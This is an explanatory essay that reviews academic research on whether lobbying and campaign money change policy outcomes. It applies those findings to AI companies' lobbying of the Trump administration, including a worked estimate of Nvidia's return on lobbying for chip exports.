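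Some companies' goals were also much harder to achieve than others'. OpenAI asked for data centers that Trump already wanted built, while Meta needed protection from 47 states. If the companies with the hardest problems hire the most lobbyists, heavy spending will often coincide with bad results even when the lobbying helps.

The choice of companies may also distort the comparison. These seven are large, and their dealings with Trump made news. A company that quietly obtained a useful change to an obscure tax rule would not appear in the table, although lobbyists may do some of their most effective work on obscure rules.

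## What research on lobbying says about money and policy

To avoid relying on newsworthy cases, political scientists and economists have sampled issues at random or followed every proposal in one field. They mostly find that the side with more money wins only slightly more often than its opponents. Some also find that lobbying is very profitable. Both can be true because even a tiny increase in the chance of winning a billion-dollar decision is worth a lot of money.

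### Why cause is hard to show

Companies lobby most when they have the most at stake, so a company that spends heavily can still lose even though lobbying reduced the damage, or win when it would have won anyway.

Company size causes a similar problem. Kim (2019) finds that firms that lobby more tend to be bigger, and a big employer may get favorable treatment without asking for it. To isolate the effect of lobbying, Kim follows politicians as they move between congressional committees. When a politician whom a company already knows joins a committee that matters to the company, lobbying becomes more valuable for reasons unrelated to the company's own prospects.

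Lobbyists also spend most of their time with people who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviews decades of research in which lobbyists concentrated on allies, avoided opponents and seldom approached the undecided. A senator who meets Meta's lobbyists and then votes Meta's way may well have planned to vote that way before the meeting.

Lobbying successes are hardest to detect when they keep a bill from being introduced. If a lawmaker drops an idea because she expects a hard fight with an industry, researchers have no vote to count.

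### Ninety-eight issues

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues picked organizations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a better chance. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

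They then sorted the participants into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. The table shows how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level government allies, such as committee chairs | 55 | 56% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
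| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| High-level government allies | 31 | 45% |

None of these results differs significantly from a coin toss. But with 64 issues, chance could move the figure for lobbying spending by about 12 points either way. The study therefore rules out a large advantage for the bigger spender but not a moderate one.

Money often didn't decide the outcome because both sides had it. When one rich group pushed for a change, others usually organized against it. Coalitions also mixed rich and poor members. For example, phone companies paid for a campaign against a telephone tax and recruited consumer groups to represent it in public. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large gap in resources between the sides. On those issues, the richer side won six of the seven times it defended existing policy and got some change in five of the 12 cases where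 it wanted change, about the same rate as for all 98 issues.

A further test, which accounted for opponents' resources and the position of the White House, found a clearer effect. Defenders of existing policy had a 76 percent chance of success after two years when their relative resources were near the bottom of the range, and a 94 percent chance when they were near the top. For challengers, the chance nearly doubled, from 17 to 32 percent. The researchers call the effect modest, and it weakened or vanished after four years. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

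Groups did best when they wanted to keep existing policy, which was unchanged after four years on 58 of the 98 issues. Baumgartner and his coauthors point out that existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so rich groups may have won their biggest advantages before the study began. Section 230, the liability shield for websites, is one such advantage. Technology companies only have to stop Congress from repealing it to keep benefiting.

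The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts these findings with the work of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined more than 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls. They found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both findings can be true, because Gilens and Page compared organized groups with the public, while Baumgartner's team compared organized groups with one another. For example, Nvidia fought Microsoft and Amazon over the GAIN AI Act, so a big technology company was going to win either way.

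### A tax break that paid $220 for every dollar

The most quoted estimate of lobbying's value comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009). The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 temporarily let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. The paper compared the savings in companies' audited tax disclosures with what the companies had spent lobbying for the break, and found more than $220 in savings for every $1 of lobbying, a return of 22,000 percent.

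The blog Tax Research UK relays a press report that 93 large companies saved more than $62 billion after spending $283 million on lobbying. Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby* (2009).

This calculation attributes the entire tax saving to lobbying, as if Congress would never have passed the break without it. It also covers only a successful campaign and omits the money companies spent lobbying for tax breaks they did not get. Companies that had never lobbied could use the low rate too, so any one company might have saved just as much in taxes by letting the others pay for the lobbying. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such a return is normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate.

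In *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014) studied the same law with a method designed to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. That return is roughly a seventh of the earlier estimate but still very high.

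### Small effects and large prizes

Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy proposals from the Congress of 2007 and 2008, including both the 45 that became law and those that failed. Kang followed proposals instead of bills because Congress often moves a proposal from one bill to another. A tax credit for solar power, for example, failed in an energy bill and then passed as part of the 2008 bank bailout.

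Lobbying reports do not divide spending by proposal, so Kang used a model to estimate how much went to each one. In the model, four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) compete over each proposal. Each coalition keeps spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of expected benefit.

On average, lobbying changed a proposal's chance of becoming law by just 0.05 percentage points. Yet Kang estimates that the coalitions earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent, which is possible because a proposal can be worth far more to a coalition than the lobbying costs. The coal coalition, for example, valued an average proposal at about $800 million and spent about $290,000 lobbying on it, so it would break even if the spending changed the proposal's chance of passing by 0.04 percentage points. The positive returns follow partly from the model, though, because Kang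 assumes that coalitions lobby only when they expect to gain.

Extra money also had much less effect than the first dollars. In Kang's estimates, spending 3,000 times as much ($3 million instead of $1,000) gives a coalition only about ten times as much influence. Even without opposition, spending $3 million in favor of a proposal raises its chances by at most about 0.05 points, while spending the same sum against a proposal can lower its chances by about 1.2 points.

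Kang warns that this difference between supporting and opposing lobbyists may disappear in another version of the model. But research on a 2009 climate bill, described in Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, also found that lobbying was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected the bill to cost them money.

Kang's results cover one industry and one Congress. They also include only proposals that made it into a bill, so they leave out any lobbying that stopped a proposal earlier.

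### What a lobbyist loses when a senator leaves

Many lobbyists used to work in Congress. Their clients may be paying for knowledge of how laws get made, or for a contact in a senator's office. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying what happens when a senator retires or loses an election. A former aide who has become a lobbyist then keeps that knowledge but loses a contact in power.

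Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used lobbying firms' reports from 1998 to 2008, a period in which 88 lobbyists had a former boss leave the Senate. They compared these lobbyists with others whose former bosses, from the same party and chamber, stayed in office. The revenue that the affected lobbyists brought in fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. It fell within six months and did not recover. Losses were substantial when the senator had sat on the powerful Finance or Appropriations committees, but there was no clear loss when the departing politician had sat on no such committee.

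This is good evidence that clients pay for access. It doesn't show whether access changes policy, since clients might be paying for early news, or overpaying. If presidents are like senators in this respect, lobbying firms that sell their closeness to Trump should lose business soon after he leaves office.

Some people with connections never register as lobbyists. In *Shadow Lobbyists*, d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020) found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when it hired former congressional officials who did not register but held jobs that could involve lobbying. The names on form LD-2 therefore don't include everyone whose connections a client is paying for.

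### Help for allies, or a purchase

Hall and Deardorff argue that clients gain from lobbying members of Congress who already agree with them because lobbying subsidizes those members' work. A member cares about many issues but has little time and a small staff. Lobbyists give a sympathetic member research, vote counts and political intelligence, so she can do more on their issue than she could have done alone. In their account, she is pursuing her own goals even though she looks as if she is working for the lobbyists.

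This theory explains why think tanks and charities with no campaign money still get many meetings. It also suggests that lobbying can affect policy even when officials act from conviction. Trump's advisers may have sincerely wanted to override state AI laws and still have moved faster, or gone further, because companies such as Andreessen Horowitz had already worked out the arguments. The theory fits the H20 decision less well, because the administration had just stopped those sales and someone had to change its mind. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds but think the conditions for it are fairly uncommon.

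The rival theory is that companies buy influence, usually by exchanging campaign contributions for legislators' votes. Its main difficulty is a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock posed in 1972: if policy is for sale, why do companies spend so little on it? *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) illustrates the puzzle with sugar. By one estimate, sugar producers saved their subsidy in 1985 with $192,000 in contributions. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years.

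If bargains like that were common, other companies would copy them, yet 40 percent of the Fortune 500 did not even have a political action committee, a fund through which companies may give limited sums to candidates. Only 4 percent of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit. Ansolabehere and his coauthors also surveyed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three-quarters of the tests, money had no significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect. The researchers conclude that most donors give to politics much as they give to charity, because they care about it and can afford to.

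For lobbying, Kang's estimates suggest another answer to Tullock's puzzle. If the first dollars have most of the effect, a company can earn a good return on a small budget and still have no reason to spend ten times as much. Meta's lobbying could therefore be effective even though the company spends only nine cents on it for every $1,000 of revenue.

The 2003 article deals mainly with small gifts under legal limits. The average individual donor in the 2000 election gave about $115. Super PACs did not yet exist, so the article offers little evidence about a $25 million gift to one. Greg Brockman's explanation that he was supporting a president he agreed with fits the comparison with charity, but a politician is more likely to remember a donor who supplies a quarter of a super PAC's income for half a year.

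### Nvidia's return on lobbying

Export limits reportedly cost Nvidia $50 billion in sales to China, and the company spent $4.95 million on lobbying in 2025. Dividing the first figure by the second, following the method of the 2009 tax study, gives about $10,100 for every dollar of lobbying. The table shows how that ratio changes under more realistic assumptions.

| Benefit counted | Amount | Per $1 of lobbying |
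|---|---|---|
| All the sales reportedly lost | $50 billion | $10,100 |
| Reported sales of H200 and related chips in China | $2.4 billion | $485 |
| Those sales minus the government's 25 percent | $1.8 billion | $364 |
| The share due to lobbying, if it raised the chance of approval by 10 points | $180 million | $36 |
| The same, if it raised the chance by 1 point | $18 million | $3.60 |
| The same, if it raised the chance by 0.05 points | $0.9 million | $0.18 |

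The $2.4 billion is revenue from one quarter. Other quarters probably added little, because few chips had reached China by July 2026 and Nvidia stopped selling them in November.

The last three rows follow Kang in subtracting the chance that the company would have won without lobbying. The formula is:

benefit from lobbying = (chance of approval with lobbying − chance without it) × value of approval

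If Trump had been 70 percent likely to approve the H200 anyway, and lobbying raised that to 80 percent, lobbying would account for a tenth of the $1.8 billion. The last row uses Kang's estimate for $3 million of unopposed lobbying in favor of an energy proposal. If that estimate applied to chips, Nvidia would have lost 82 cents of every dollar it spent on lobbying.

Nobody knows which row is right, and a company as large as Nvidia may have changed the odds much more than an energy coalition does. But even the higher rows overstate the return on lobbying, because they use sales rather than profit and leave out the $2.54 million that Nvidia spent in the first half of 2026, which would lower every ratio by about a third. The ratios also count anything Jensen Huang achieved in person as a result of the lobbying budget, although his meetings with Trump cost very little.

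Nvidia could not have known in advance how few chips it would sell. With $50 billion at stake, lobbying would have been worth the cost if it improved Nvidia's odds by one in 10,000, so the company's decision to lobby isn't evidence that lobbying worked.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to favor the industry it is supposed to regulate habitually, rather than only in one decision the industry lobbied for. Hall and Deardorff trace the purchase theory partly to scholars such as the economist George Stigler, who saw interest groups as opportunists that might take over public authority altogether.

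Capture in AI policy could mean that companies persuade officials not to regulate at all, or that they help write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Critics could therefore accuse a company of capture whether it opposed a safety law or supported one, so the accusation needs evidence about how officials behaved.

The best evidence of capture in Trump's administration is that David Sacks shaped AI policy while keeping investments in the industry. The evidence for capture at BIS is weaker, because a captured agency would hardly have needed its political chief to push the H200 licenses through. If the industry captured anyone, it was a few people near the top, who may have agreed with it from the start.

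The four main studies of lobbying use data from before 2010, long before companies began lobbying heavily on AI. The studies show how lobbying has usually worked, but AI companies may have unusual wealth and access to the president.

### One president instead of Congress

Most of this research concerns Congress, where a proposal can fail in committee or in either chamber, or be vetoed by the president. This favors the status quo because opponents need to win only once. Trump could change the rules on H200 exports without a vote, so Nvidia's opponents did not have that advantage.

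Baumgartner and colleagues measured what happened when a president took sides. Existing policy had an 88 percent chance of surviving two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. Challengers had a 24 percent chance of winning some change when the administration was not against them, and a 6 percent chance when it was. These estimates rest on few cases, since the administration opposed the status quo on 12 issues and defended it on 18. Still, the 59-point drop for existing policy is more than three times the 18 points that greater resources added to its defenders' chances. For challengers, the president's opposition mattered about as much as money did.

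In the same study, the side with more high-level allies won only 45 percent of the time. This result looks contradictory, but the category also included party leaders in Congress, and both sides often had some.

By these odds, Nvidia's victory over the GAIN AI Act was unsurprising. It was defending existing policy with White House support, and groups in that position usually win whatever they spend. The failure to override state AI laws in 2025 was more unusual, because the president wanted the change and Congress still refused. Bill Clinton also turned to an executive order when Congress blocked him. Drug companies, which had more resources than the activists opposing them, had persuaded lawmakers to drop a measure on cheap AIDS drugs for Africa. Clinton sided with the activists and put the measure into effect himself.

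There is less research on federal agencies. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a study of trade rulings by a Commerce Department office, which found that an industry's campaign contributions typically had no effect on its chances. But officials make those rulings under detailed legal standards, while Trump made the H200 decision himself. Hall and Miler extend the subsidy theory to agencies, arguing that lobbyists help sympathetic members of Congress challenge agency decisions. On chip exports, Nvidia's opponents could do this as easily as Nvidia could.

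Money may matter more when one person makes the decision. In Congress, a gift reaches one of 535 members, and rivals can support the others. None of these studies measured gifts to a president's library or ballroom, or the effect of direct negotiation between a donor and the decision-maker. However, an executive who can phone the president needs lobbyists less, so lobbying budgets may be even worse predictors of presidential decisions than of votes in Congress.

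Decisions by one president are also easier to reverse. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department limited the land that mining companies could use to process ore. The industry asked Congress to overturn the policy but got an exemption for only one mine. After George W. Bush took office, his appointees rescinded the whole policy.
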